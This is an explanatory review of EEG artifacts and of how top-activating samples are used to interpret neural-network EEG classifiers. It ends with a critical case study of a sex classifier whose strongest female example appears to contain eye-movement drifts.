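# Explaining EEG classifiers with their top-activating samples, and the problem of eye-movement artifacts

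## EEG classifiers and the non-brain signals in their input

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Hospitals use it in diagnosis, and over the past decade researchers have trained neural networks to sort EEG recordings into classes, such as healthy and ill or male and female. Such a network outputs a number for each class but no explanation. One way to study the network is to run every recording in a dataset through it and find the one that produces the highest output for a given class. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (Truong, Makeig and Delorme, 2021) applies this method to a network that classifies EEG by sex. The top recording for the female class showed strong drifts, which probably came from the person's eyes.

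How eye movements can end up there depends on two things: what an EEG electrode picks up, and what a network computes from it.

### What EEG measures

When many cells in a patch of cortex are active in synchrony, their combined electric field reaches the scalp. An EEG channel is the voltage difference between one electrode and a reference, which may be another electrode or the average of all electrodes. Because the head conducts electricity, the field from a single patch spreads to nearly every electrode. *ICLabel* (Pion-Tonachini, Kreutz-Delgado and Makeig, 2019) describes each channel as a linear mixture of all the sources whose fields reach it, with weights that depend on each source's position and orientation. Some of these sources are outside the brain. Any part of the recorded voltage that doesn't come from the brain is called an artifact.

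The brain's part of an EEG signal is small and is measured in microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt). Published figures differ because authors measure different things. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives 5–20 µV for typical EEG. *Implementation of a Convolutional Neural Network for Eye Blink Artifacts Removal* (Jurczak, Kołodziej and Majkowski, 2022) gives a standard deviation of 5–15 µV, and 45–100 µV from the lowest point to the highest, in recordings of people doing a memory task. These figures are compatible, since a fluctuating signal spans several times its standard deviation.

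Researchers usually describe EEG by how its power divides among frequency bands. The band limits below come from Razmara and colleagues; other authors use slightly different ones.

| Band | Frequency | Typical setting | Non-brain signals in the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5–4 Hz | Deep sleep | Blinks, eye movements, sweat, shifting electrodes |
| Theta | 4–8 Hz | Memory, cognitive control | Blinks, eye movements |
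| Alpha | 8–12 Hz | Relaxed wakefulness, eyes closed, back of the head | Sideways eye movements, heartbeat |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | Motor control | Muscles |
| Gamma | 30–100 Hz and above | Local cortical processing | Muscles, including those that turn the eyes |

Every band has its contaminants, so no choice of frequency range yields pure brain signal.

### From an epoch to a class

For classification, researchers cut the continuous recording into epochs, which typically last two to four seconds and include all channels. An epoch is an array of numbers with one row per channel and one column per time point. A two-second epoch from 24 channels, measured 128 times a second, is a 24 by 256 array.

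Most networks in this field are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of weights. Each filter slides over the array, and at every position the layer multiplies the numbers underneath by the weights and adds up the products. This produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the epoch. The network then sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Further convolutional layers apply the same operations to the previous layer's maps. The network of Truong and colleagues has six convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 6,144 units connected to every output of the layer before, and then two output neurons, one per sex. It has about 12.7 million adjustable weights.

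The value of an output neuron is its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A last step, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes and logits z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first class is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(z₂ − z₁)).

With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10, although the first neuron is far more active in the second case. A probability can also rise because the other class's logit has fallen. Truong and colleagues therefore used the logits, not the probabilities, when they synthesized inputs to excite a single output neuron.

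Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. It doesn't identify which voltages come from the brain. Deep networks for EEG commonly take raw or lightly processed signals, so the filters also receive any artifacts in the recordings, and a large voltage can produce a large activation.

### The eyes

The cornea, at the front of the eye, is electrically positive, and the retina, at the back, is negative. The eyeball is therefore a dipole, a pair of separated charges, that turns with the gaze. An electrode becomes more positive when the cornea moves towards it and more negative when the cornea moves away.

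Plöchl, Ossandón and König (2012), in *Combining EEG and eye tracking*, measured the voltage shift that eye movements produce in EEG, using 64 channels and an eye-tracking camera. The 14 participants made saccades, quick jumps of the gaze from one point to another, of roughly 11.5 and 23 degrees. Doubling the size of the jump roughly doubled the voltage shift, and the pattern over the scalp stayed the same. Leftward and rightward saccades gave mirror-image patterns, but looking down produced a larger shift than looking up.

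A saccade appears in the time series as a step, where the voltage jumps and stays at its new level while the eye holds its new position. The added power is mostly below 10 Hz and strongest at the front of the head, though Razmara and colleagues report that sideways saccades add power up to about 20 Hz.

During a blink, the eyelid slides down over the positive cornea and connects it electrically to the skin of the forehead. The voltage there rises and falls in a smooth bump, whatever the direction of gaze. According to *Detecting Blinks in Healthy and Parkinson's EEG A Deep Learning Perspective* (Lensky and Qiu, 2025), the bump often exceeds 100 µV and is largest at Fp1 and Fp2, the two electrodes directly above the eyes. The eyelid also keeps sliding for another 30–300 milliseconds after an upward saccade, which adds a second, smaller deflection of opposite sign.

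Blinks, vertical saccades and horizontal saccades produce different scalp maps because their sources point in different directions. In dipole models like those in *Ear-EEG sensitivity modeling for neural sources and ocular artifacts* (2023), the dipole for a blink points roughly from front to back, the dipole for a vertical saccade points up or down, and the dipole for a horizontal saccade points to the side.

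The muscles that rotate the eyeball during a saccade also produce a brief spike, which begins about 5 milliseconds before the eye moves. Its size hardly depends on the size of the movement. Even microsaccades, involuntary jumps of less than a degree that people make once or twice a second while staring at a fixed point, produce such spikes. Each spike appears as a burst of power across 30–100 Hz, so the eyes contaminate the high frequencies of the EEG as well as the low ones.

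Eye movements can cause slow drifts in two ways. When the eyes roll slowly, the voltage follows them. The recording equipment can also turn a fast movement into a slow signal. EEG systems usually include a high-pass filter, which suppresses very low frequencies and so cannot hold a constant level. After a saccade abruptly changes the voltage, the filtered signal gradually returns towards zero, and Plöchl and colleagues warn that this can affect the data for several seconds.

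A first-order high-pass filter with cutoff frequency f reduces a step to exp(−2πft) of its original size after t seconds. With a cutoff of 0.1 Hz, a common choice, a step of 100 µV shrinks to about 28 µV in two seconds. A two-second epoch that starts just after the saccade therefore contains a drift of about 70 µV but no visible eye movement.

### Muscles, heart and electrodes

Muscle activity appears in EEG as dense, jagged, broadband noise. *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* (Muthukumaraswamy, 2013) gives its range as about 20–300 Hz. The paper puts the peak at around 30–40 Hz for the muscle that wrinkles the brow and 50–60 Hz for the chewing muscle. *ICA-S3M* (2026), a paper on automatic artifact removal, places the lower end of the range below 10 Hz. The noise is strongest at the edge of the electrode array, near the temples, jaw and neck.

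Much of the muscle activity in EEG can't be seen by inspecting the recording. Muthukumaraswamy describes experiments that compared volunteers' EEG with and without a drug that paralysed their muscles. Without the drug, resting power was about 5 times higher at 40 Hz and about 10 times higher at 80 Hz, even at electrodes near the middle of the head. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (2022) compared several cleaning methods against recordings from six fully paralysed people. It found that the muscle signal left after cleaning increasingly outweighed the brain signal above 25 Hz and with distance from the top of the head. It concludes that few psychiatric findings on beta or gamma power can be relied upon.

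The heart generates a field that travels through the body to the scalp. When the field is strong, it is easy to recognize because it repeats with every beat and has the sharp peak seen in a cardiogram, the QRS complex. *Model-based cardiac field artefact correction for OP-MEG* (2026) describes the field's map on the head as distinctly asymmetrical and reports that it affects many sensors at frequencies up to 30 Hz. The map often resembles a diagonal slope from the left back of the head to the right front. A separate pulse artifact occurs when an electrode near a blood vessel moves slightly with each beat.

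Electrodes also produce artifacts. When an electrode briefly loses contact, its channel shows a pop, an abrupt spike or step that is absent from neighbouring channels. When an electrode shifts gently against the skin, its channel's baseline wanders. *Motion Artifacts in Dynamic EEG Recordings* (2024) shows this wandering in people walking, as slow swings that follow the rhythm of the movement and are largely confined to single channels. *Analysis of a Low-Cost EEG Monitoring System and Dry Electrodes* identifies the standing voltage between an electrode's metal and the salts on its surface as another cause of large drifts.

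Sweat also contaminates EEG recordings. Sweat glands produce slowly changing potentials, at 0–0.5 Hz according to Razmara and colleagues, and sweat alters the contact between electrode and skin. *A Protocol for Comparing Dry and Wet EEG Electrodes During Sleep* reports that dry electrodes picked up slow, high-amplitude waves, possibly from sweat glands, that a person scoring the recording could easily have mistaken for the slow waves of deep sleep.

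A drift alone does not identify the eyes as its source, but its scalp map can help. A drift from a sideways eye movement should have opposite signs on the left and right of the forehead, while a drift on only one channel suggests a problem with the electrode. An electrooculogram (EOG), recorded from electrodes next to the eyes, is better evidence because a drift from the eyes will appear there at the same time and be much larger.

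The amplitudes of all these signals compare as follows.

| Signal | Amplitude | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical EEG | 5–20 µV | Razmara and colleagues |
| Gamma activity of the brain | Can be under 1 µV | Muthukumaraswamy |
| Blinks and vertical eye movements, front of the head | Often 100–200 µV | Razmara and colleagues |
| Blinks, range used in simulation | 0–650 µV | Jurczak and colleagues |
| Muscle activity, temples | About 100 µV | Muthukumaraswamy |
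| Pulse artifact | Tens of µV | Razmara and colleagues |

Jurczak and colleagues set 650 µV as the upper limit for artificial blinks after looking at real ones, so the figure describes an extreme. Even an ordinary blink is around ten times as large as the underlying EEG.

### Removing artifacts, and what removal leaves behind

The simplest remedy is to throw away contaminated epochs, but this can remove a large part of the data. Two other methods are meant to subtract the artifact and keep the rest.

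EOG regression treats the eye signal as a known ingredient. For each EEG channel it estimates what fraction of the vertical and horizontal EOG leaks in, and subtracts that fraction:

cleaned EEG = recorded EEG − β₁ × vertical EOG − β₂ × horizontal EOG.

Electrodes beside the eyes also pick up activity from the front of the brain, so subtracting their signal removes some brain signal too. Eyelid and eyeball signals also reach the scalp in different proportions, so one pair of fractions per channel cannot fit both. When Plöchl and colleagues tested regression, it overcorrected for blinks and undercorrected for saccades at electrodes further back on the head.

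Independent component analysis (ICA) needs no eye electrodes. It starts from the mixture described earlier, X = W × S, where X holds the recorded channels, S the unknown source signals and W the proportions in which each source reaches each electrode. ICA searches for the W that makes the sources in S as statistically independent as possible. Each resulting component has a time course and a fixed scalp map. The analyst decides which components come from the eyes, sets them to zero and mixes the rest back together.

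For large datasets, a program often makes that decision. ICLabel, a classifier by Pion-Tonachini and colleagues, assigns each component a probability of being brain, eye, muscle, heart, line noise (interference from the mains supply), channel noise or other. They trained it on nearly 6,000 components labelled by volunteers and tested it on 130 labelled by six experts. It did very well on eye components. Averaged over classes, it correctly classified 84% of components when the choice was brain or not brain, and 60% with all seven categories. The 60% figure is unreliable because the test set contained only one heart component, which counts for a seventh of the average.

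ICA assumes that each source keeps the same scalp map throughout and that the sources are independent. Neither assumption holds exactly. For instance, people's eyes react to what they are shown, so eye signals and brain responses tend to occur together. A component can then contain some of both, and deleting it removes brain signal along with the eye signal. ICA also needs plenty of data, and a common rule is to use 20 × k² time points for k channels. For 64 channels, that is 81,920 time points, or almost three minutes at 500 measurements a second.

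In tests by Plöchl and colleagues, ICA clearly outperformed regression. It completely removed the voltage steps and eyelid artifacts from the averaged data, but reduced the muscle spike at the start of a saccade by only about 75%. ICA also changed data from periods of steady fixation, which they attribute mostly to microsaccades rather than lost brain signal.

Slow drifts can upset the ICA computation, so analysts commonly apply a high-pass filter at 0.5–1 Hz before running it. Applying the same filter to the data being analyzed would remove most of the drift, but it would also distort slow brain responses. Razmara and colleagues advise a cutoff near 0.1 Hz when those responses matter.

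It is hard to measure how much brain signal any of these methods removes, because nobody can record the same EEG both with and without eye movements. Jurczak and colleagues instead generated artificial EEG and added artificial blinks, which gave them a clean original for comparison. This comparison covers only the simple signals their generator produced.

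## How top-activating samples are selected

A top-activating sample is a real epoch from the dataset that gives a chosen neuron one of its highest activations. To find such samples, researchers freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change, and run every epoch through it. They record the neuron's activation for each epoch, sort the epochs by this number and inspect the first few. If D is the dataset, θ the frozen weights and a(θ, x) the neuron's activation for the epoch x, the top sample is

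x_top = argmax a(θ, x), over all x in D,

where argmax means the x that gives the largest value. The top k samples are the k epochs in D with the largest values.

In a classifier, an output neuron is the obvious choice. The same search works for convolutional filters inside the network, but researchers must first reduce each filter's activation map to a single number. Using the maximum favours epochs with one brief event that fits the filter, while using the mean favours epochs in which the pattern recurs. An inner unit can also be very active without affecting the output much, so a newer method, relevance maximization, ranks samples by the unit's contribution to the output instead of its activation.

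### Origins in computer vision

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* for networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. They saw it as a simple way to find out what a unit does, but they weren't satisfied with it because it doesn't specify how many samples to keep or how to work out what they have in common. Often only part of an input causes the high activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

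Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, applied the method on a large scale. They treated a single unit of an image network as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation for about 10 million image regions that the network had not seen in training, sorted the regions by activation, removed those that overlapped a higher-ranked one, and displayed the highest-ranked ones that remained. Some units responded most strongly to people or text, and others to dot patterns or shiny reflections. Girshick and colleagues avoided averaging the regions because an average would have blurred together the different things that activate a unit.

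Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, displayed the nine strongest activations for each filter instead of only the strongest. They also traced each activation back through the network to the pixels that caused it. For one filter, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the traced pixels showed that the filter was responding to the grass in the background.

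### Real samples and synthetic ones

Erhan and colleagues went on to drop the restriction to existing data. They searched through all possible inputs of a given size and called this activation maximization:

x* = argmax a(θ, x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the input (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit, the search could often raise the activation simply by making the input larger.

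The search starts from random numbers. A program computes the gradient, which tells it, for every value in the input, how fast the activation would rise if that value increased. It then moves the whole input a small step in that direction:

x ← x + η × ∂a(θ, x)/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. For EEG, each step adjusts the voltage of every channel at every time point, while the network's weights stay fixed. After each step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the input to the average norm of their dataset. A ranking of real epochs usually includes no such rescaling, so a recording with large voltages enters the comparison at full size.

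A limit on the norm isn't enough to make the result look natural. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains, unconstrained optimization of an image produces noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns that strongly excite the network. The article attributes them partly to the pooling steps, which imprint a checkerboard on the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still describes the same problem. The usual remedy is regularization, which subtracts a penalty R(x) for unnatural inputs:

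x* = argmax [a(θ, x) − R(x)].

Truong and colleagues combined two penalties when they synthesized EEG for their sex classifier. One, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring values, and the other grows with the absolute size of the values. They also shifted the input randomly during the search (jittering) and stopped after 400 steps because the output was barely changing.

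*Feature Visualization* notes that penalizing high frequencies in images suppresses real edges along with the noise. In EEG, a penalty on differences between neighbouring time points reduces beta and gamma activity, whether or not the classifier uses it. The spectrum of a synthetic epoch therefore depends on both the regularizer and the network.

A synthetic epoch may look unlike any real EEG and is then hard to interpret. Real epochs avoid this problem because they were recorded from a person. A researcher can check who the person was, what the EOG showed at that moment and whether an electrode had come loose.

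Real samples can also be easier to learn from than synthetic images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw images that strongly activated part of an image network, then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it. They chose correctly in 82% of cases after seeing synthetic images and in 92% after seeing real ones, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With only one example image, the figures were 65% and 73%.

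The task was easy because one of the two photographs came from the top of the activation range and the other from the bottom. People who knew such networks did no better than lay people, presumably because anyone can recognize what a photograph shows. Few people can read 24 voltage traces as easily, so the advantage may be smaller for EEG.

*Feature Visualization* argues for synthetic inputs because optimization can separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs with the cause. If a person moved their eyes while becoming drowsy, a real two-second epoch contains both the eye movement and the drowsy brain activity, and the ranking doesn't show whether either one caused the activation.

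### Choices that change the ranking

Selecting "the samples with the highest activation" requires the researcher to make several decisions, including whether to rank by logit or by probability. For example, a researcher might have two samples and a classifier with two output neurons, and want the top sample for class 1.

| Sample | Logit of class 1 | Logit of class 2 | Difference | Probability of class 1 |
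|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 5 | −1 | 6 | 0.998 |

Sample A ranks first by logit, but sample B ranks first by probability and by the difference between the two logits, which always gives the same order as probability. A third sample with logits of 13 for class 1 and 14 for class 2 would top the logit ranking for class 1, even though the network assigns it to class 2.

Sample A ranks high because something in it raises both logits. Its two logits average 11.5, compared with 2 for B. Adding the same amount to both logits does not change the softmax probabilities, and the usual training objective is computed from those probabilities, so it does not directly constrain the average. A feature of the recording that raises both logits equally can therefore put an epoch at the top of the logit ranking without helping the network tell the classes apart.

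*Feature Visualization* recommends logits over probabilities for synthesis because they gave better-looking images. It suggests that this may be because a probability also depends on the other classes, or because optimizing through softmax is difficult. Neither reason applies well to ranking real samples, because ranking involves no optimization and evidence against class 2 is a legitimate part of a decision for class 1. The logit is the right quantity for finding what excites the neuron, and the difference between the two logits is right for finding what makes the network confident. The difference is also more practical than the probability. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, the probability rounds to exactly 1 once the difference exceeds about 17, so all samples beyond that point tie for first place.

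Another decision is which data to search. A large network can partly memorize its training epochs, including quirks such as one person's badly fitting electrode, and may respond to them differently than to similar epochs from someone else. Searching held-out data avoids this. Epochs from the same person resemble one another, so the held-out data should come from people who are not in the training set. Zeiler and Fergus used held-out images, as did Girshick and colleagues. *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) plotted the held-out EEG segments that most strongly activated parts of a network for classifying stages in the development of epilepsy in rats. Searching the training data can still uncover odd recordings that may have influenced the weights.

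Researchers can also restrict the search by true class and by whether the network classified the epoch correctly. If they keep only correctly classified epochs, they see what the network treats as typical of a class but not what causes its errors. Truong and colleagues therefore made separate lists for correctly and incorrectly classified recordings of each sex. An unrestricted list mixes correct and incorrect classifications, and readers can't tell them apart without the labels.

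A ranking of people can differ greatly from a ranking of epochs. If each person contributes 80 epochs, one person might have a single epoch with an activation of 30 and 79 with an activation of 2, for a sum of 188. Another might have an activation of 3 in every epoch, for a sum of 240. The first person has the top epoch, but the second has the higher sum and so ranks higher as a person. Summing thus reduces the influence of one strange epoch, but not of an artifact that recurs throughout someone's recording. A sum also tends to favour people with more epochs, so a mean is fairer when the number of epochs varies between people.

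The number of samples shown also matters. In a dataset of 40,000 epochs, the top nine make up about 0.02% of the data. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that the top nine images may reflect only one of many kinds of feature that a unit prefers. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a unit in an image network that looked like a detector of monarch butterflies because its high activations came mostly from images of them. But monarch images also occurred throughout the rest of the unit's activation range, and 72 of them, or 5.8%, gave an activation of exactly zero.

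The remedy is to also look at samples from the middle and bottom of the ranking, which show whether the supposed feature is absent where the activation is low. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants tended to do better when they saw nine examples instead of one, and when they saw the least activating images as well as the most activating ones.

A longer list helps little if every sample in it shows the same event. This can happen because EEG researchers often cut a recording into overlapping windows. If a window of 522 time points moves forward one point at a time, a trial of 1,000 points yields 479 windows, and a single blink may appear in most of them. Girshick and colleagues solved the equivalent problem in images by removing overlapping regions. In EEG, keeping only one window per trial removes the overlap, but the whole list can still come from one person's trials.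 Limiting the number of windows per person prevents that.

### A movement decoder examined layer by layer

Bashivan, Yeasin and colleagues (2015) made early use of the method on EEG in *Learning Representations from EEG with Deep Recurrent-Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network estimated how many letters a person was holding in memory. For each trial, they computed the power in the theta, alpha and beta bands at every electrode and drew it as a map of the head, with one colour channel per band. The network received these maps instead of voltages. For selected filters, they displayed the nine training maps with the highest average activation across the filter's whole output. Some filters responded to theta or beta power at the front of the head, or alpha power further back, which earlier research had linked to memory load. Such maps keep the location and frequency of a signal but discard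 its waveform, so an eye movement and a frontal theta rhythm can look alike in them.

*Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks* (Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball, 2017) applied the method to voltages. The recordings came from 14 people, with 128 electrodes and roughly 1,000 four-second trials per person. In each trial, the person moved their left hand, right hand or both feet, or rested. Hartmann and colleagues trained a separate network for each person, using a design from *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*. On average, the networks classified 88.6% of test trials correctly.

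They examined filters in four convolutional layers rather than output neurons. For each filter, they took the highest 10% of unit activations over all training trials, with at most one from any trial. Each unit depends on only a limited stretch of the input, so they cut out that stretch for each selected activation and called it a most-activating input window. They then standardized the windows by subtracting each window's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and took the median across windows at every time point.

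To test whether the filters had learned rhythms, they fitted two curves to the windows and to their medians, a sinusoid and a straight line:

y = o + a × cos(ξx + θ) and y = mx + b.

Here x is time; o, a, ξ and θ are the sinusoid's offset, amplitude, frequency and phase; and m and b are the line's slope and intercept. The sinusoid fitted better in every layer, though only slightly in the last. The better fit is weak evidence on its own, because a sinusoid with a free frequency can match a straight line almost perfectly by using a small piece of a very long wave, and so should hardly ever fit worse. The fitted frequencies and the shapes of the medians are more informative.

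| Layer | Frequencies fitted to the medians | Typical shape of the medians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha, beta and high gamma | Sinusoids of various frequencies |
| 2 | High gamma gone | Smooth alpha waves, some beta waves, some flat lines |
| 3 | Beta gone | Mostly alpha waves |
| 4 | Alpha much reduced | Some flat at first, then a growing oscillation |

Some oscillations in layer 4 looked more like the mu rhythm than a pure sinusoid. The mu rhythm is an arch-shaped wave from the brain's movement areas. Hartmann and colleagues took this resemblance as first evidence that the last layer detects more complex patterns.

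A second experiment showed that later layers still respond to fast rhythms, although the table might suggest otherwise. Hartmann and colleagues altered either the amplitude or the phase of each frequency in the input (the phase is the point in its cycle at which a wave starts) and measured how the filters' activity changed. From layer 2 on, the filters reacted to the amplitude of high gamma but no longer to its phase. The same change happened for beta in layer 3 and for alpha in layer 4. Once a filter responds to a rhythm regardless of phase, its top windows contain that rhythm at many different phases. Peaks in some windows then coincide with troughs in others, so the median is flat even though every window may contain a strong wave.

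The median hides single artifacts even more thoroughly. If one of 80 windows contains a blink, the median at each time point moves by at most a small step between neighbouring values, however large the blink is. Slow drifts also cancel if they rise in half of the windows and fall in the other half. Standardization removes the other clue, amplitude, so drifts of 100 µV and 5 µV look identical if they have the same shape. Hartmann and colleagues also plotted each set of windows at one representative electrode, so the plots can miss an eye movement that is large only at the front of the head.

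These choices fit the study's aim of finding what a filter's top windows have in common, but the medians can't show whether eye movements were among the most activating inputs. Checking this requires the individual windows, in microvolts and on all channels.

### Recent work on EEG models

EEG studies rarely ranked real samples by activation when *Deep learning-based electroencephalography analysis* (2019) reviewed the field. Only 27% of the studies it reviewed had inspected their trained networks, and it lists only one that analyzed the most-activating input windows. Studies from 2025 and 2026 often explain EEG networks in other ways, many of which involve averaging.

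Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025), in *What does my network learn?*, trained networks to tell which image a person was seeing or whether a sound had played. They mapped the channels and time points that influenced the output, using only correctly classified trials, and averaged the maps over trials and then over people. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) studies networks that detect depression. It also averages influence scores, first over time within each segment, and then combines them per person. *ERP-XTTN* (2026) separates correct from incorrect classifications of each class, as Truong and colleagues did, but plots the average waveform of each group. Such averages describe typical trials well but can hide exceptional ones.

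EEG foundation models are large networks trained on many recordings and then adapted to various tasks. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) relates the internal activity of three such models to 63 hand-crafted features, such as the power in a frequency band. This approach covers the whole dataset instead of only the top-activating samples, but it can only find features that are on the list.

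Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, studied units inside two EEG foundation models and one image model by editing the input. Removing the alpha band changed the units' activity 7.33 times as much as removing an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. Much of this apparent preference for alpha came from the size of the change in voltage, because EEG has much more power in the alpha band. When Cao and colleagues made the two edits equally large, the ratio fell to 1.42. In unedited trials, the units most sensitive to alpha removal were, on average, slightly less active when alpha power was high, with a correlation of −0.073.

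## The sex classifier whose strongest example looked like eye movement

Truong and colleagues presented the study in 2021 at BIBM, an IEEE conference on bioinformatics and biomedicine. They hoped to use a trained network to generate hypotheses. If a network can tell two groups of people apart by their EEG, finding out what it responds to might reveal a difference between their brains that nobody had thought of. An eye movement at the top of the ranking is a problem for this plan, because a network that relies on eye movements reveals little about brains.

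### Resting EEG with closed eyes

The recordings come from the Healthy Brain Network, a New York project that studies people aged 5 to 21. *An open resource for transdiagnostic research in pediatric mental health* (Alexander, Escalera and colleagues, 2017) explains that the project advertises to families with concerns about a child's psychiatric symptoms, so many participants have a psychiatric condition. Researchers still use the recordings, and *Temporal Feature Extractors in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a foundation model pretrained on nine of the dataset's eleven releases.

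Only 787 of the 2,224 participants then available were female. To balance the classes, the group kept all 787 and added the first 787 males in order of ID (Truong, Khalid and Delorme, 2023, *Deep learning applied to EEG data with different montages using spatial attention*). They also checked that the ages of the two sexes matched. Otherwise, a network could have used age as a clue to sex, since EEG changes quickly during childhood.

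The resting session follows a procedure from *A resource for assessing information processing in the developing brain* (Langer, Ho and colleagues, 2017). A recorded voice tells participants to open their eyes for 20 seconds and then close them for 40 seconds, five times. The sex classifier received only the eyes-closed periods, without the first and last three seconds of each. Truong, Sinha and colleagues (2022), who released the processed recordings in *A streamable large-scale clinical EEG dataset for Deep Learning*, chose these periods "to avoid eye saccade artifacts". The participants' mean age was about 10.5 years.

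A companion paper on the classifier, *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Applied to Electroencephalography* (2021), describes the input as minimally processed. The group resampled the signal at 128 Hz, kept frequencies from 0.25 to 25 Hz, and measured every channel against the average of the two mastoids, the bones behind the ears. They kept 24 of the 128 channels and cut each person's 170 seconds into non-overlapping two-second epochs, which gave about 81 epochs per person.

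A program also replaced bad channels with values interpolated from other electrodes. It flagged channels that went flat, carried too much line noise or correlated too weakly with the signal predicted from the other channels. An eye movement can easily pass these checks because it appears in many channels at once. The group removed no bad epochs. *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation*, a later study of sex classification, describes the group's cleaning as "possibly more liberal" than its own.

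People don't blink while their eyes are closed, but their eyes still move, and the review *Electrooculograms for Human–Computer Interaction* notes that these movements still change the voltage around the eyes. Resting with closed eyes also makes people drowsy, and according to Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, the eyes of drowsy people roll slowly from side to side at 0.25–0.5 Hz. A two-second epoch contains half a cycle to one cycle of this movement, which would look like a drift. The group's filter lets these frequencies through.

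Closing the eyes could also leave a drift. The recording equipment had a high-pass filter at 0.1 Hz. A first-order filter with this cutoff retains about 15% of a voltage step after three seconds, which is when the first epoch of each eyes-closed period begins.

### Training and accuracy

The group split the participants into three sets in a nominal 60:30:10 ratio and kept all of each person's epochs in the same set.

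| Set | People | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 885 | 71,300 |
| Validation | 492 | 39,868 |
| Test | 197 | 16,006 |

Truong and colleagues trained the network for 70 passes through the training set and used the validation set to help decide when to stop. They did not use batch normalization, a common step that rescales the activations inside a network. Over ten training runs, each starting from different random weights, the network classified 80.6% of single epochs correctly. Combining the predictions for 40 epochs from the same person by vote gave an accuracy of 85.1%.

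Voting improves accuracy surprisingly little. If the network had an independent 80.6% chance of being right on each epoch, a majority of 40 epochs would be right for more than 99.9% of people. The errors must therefore cluster by person, with the network almost always right about most people and consistently wrong about a minority. It appears to respond largely to properties that persist throughout a person's recording.

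Resting EEG has many such properties. Langer and colleagues cite earlier work that identified individuals from their resting EEG with 88% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. A persistent property could be a brain rhythm, the thickness of the skull, or a habit of moving the eyes, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between these.

### The top epoch for the female neuron

Truong and colleagues ran the epochs through the trained network and sorted them into four categories, arbitrarily treating female as the positive class. Within each category, they ranked the epochs by the logit of the predicted class.

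| Category | True sex | Predicted sex | Neuron used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Female | Female | Female |
| True negative | Male | Male | Male |
| False positive | Male | Female | Female |
| False negative | Female | Male | Male |

The epoch with the drifts ranked first among the true positives, which are the epochs from female participants that the network classified correctly. If the search covered the validation set, and the network was about equally accurate for both sexes, this epoch outranked roughly 16,000 others.

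The published figure shows the epoch's voltage traces and power spectrum. Its caption calls the sample "non-physiological" and describes "strong drifts that likely represent eye movements". The term "non-physiological" is slightly confusing, since eye movements do come from the body, but here it means that the drifts don't look like brain activity. "Likely" is a fair word. Slow rolling of the eyes would fit the recording conditions, but sweat and shifting electrodes also cause drifts, and the figure includes no scalp map that could help tell them apart.

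Truong and colleagues write that the top samples for either sex "are not always physiologically plausible". They infer that some learned features are hard to interpret from the time series or the spectrum. But the feature may be easy to interpret and not come from the brain.

The paper's methods section describes searching the training set, but its results section describes searching the validation set. This matters because the network may have partly memorized its training epochs, so a high activation for an odd epoch is better evidence of a general response if the epoch came from the validation set. The search probably used the validation set, since the study's final comparison of male and female spectra also did.

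Truong and colleagues didn't compare the drifts with an EOG, although they probably could have done so with these recordings. The full 128-channel net has electrodes on the forehead and at the corners of the eyes, and Langer and colleagues, who used the same type of net, treated nine of them as EOG channels. An eye tracker also ran during the EEG sessions. Its camera couldn't have followed a pupil behind a closed lid, but it could have shown whether the participant briefly opened their eyes.

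They also didn't count how many of the top samples contained artifacts. The drifting epoch could be the only such sample among the top hundred or one of ninety, and these two cases would support very different conclusions about the network. They didn't remove the drift and run the epoch through the network again either, which would have shown how much of the activation depended on the drift.

### From epochs to people

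Truong and colleagues then ranked people instead of epochs. For each person, they summed each output neuron's logits over all their epochs. They selected the 20 people with the highest sums in each of the four categories and averaged their power spectra over people and channels.

The spectra of correctly classified males and females differed at all frequencies, most of all near 10 Hz (alpha). The spectra of misclassified males and females differed by a fairly constant amount from 1 to 30 Hz, with the largest differences at 4–8 Hz (theta) and 20–23 Hz (beta). Each misclassified group had spectra much like those of the correctly classified group of the opposite sex.

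This resemblance is partly a result of the selection. The true positives and the false positives were both selected by the female neuron's response, so they should share whatever excites it. If the neuron responded to slow eye movements, both groups would contain people who moved their eyes a lot, and their spectra would also look alike. The resemblance therefore shows that the neuron's response correlates with some feature of the spectrum, but not where that feature comes from.

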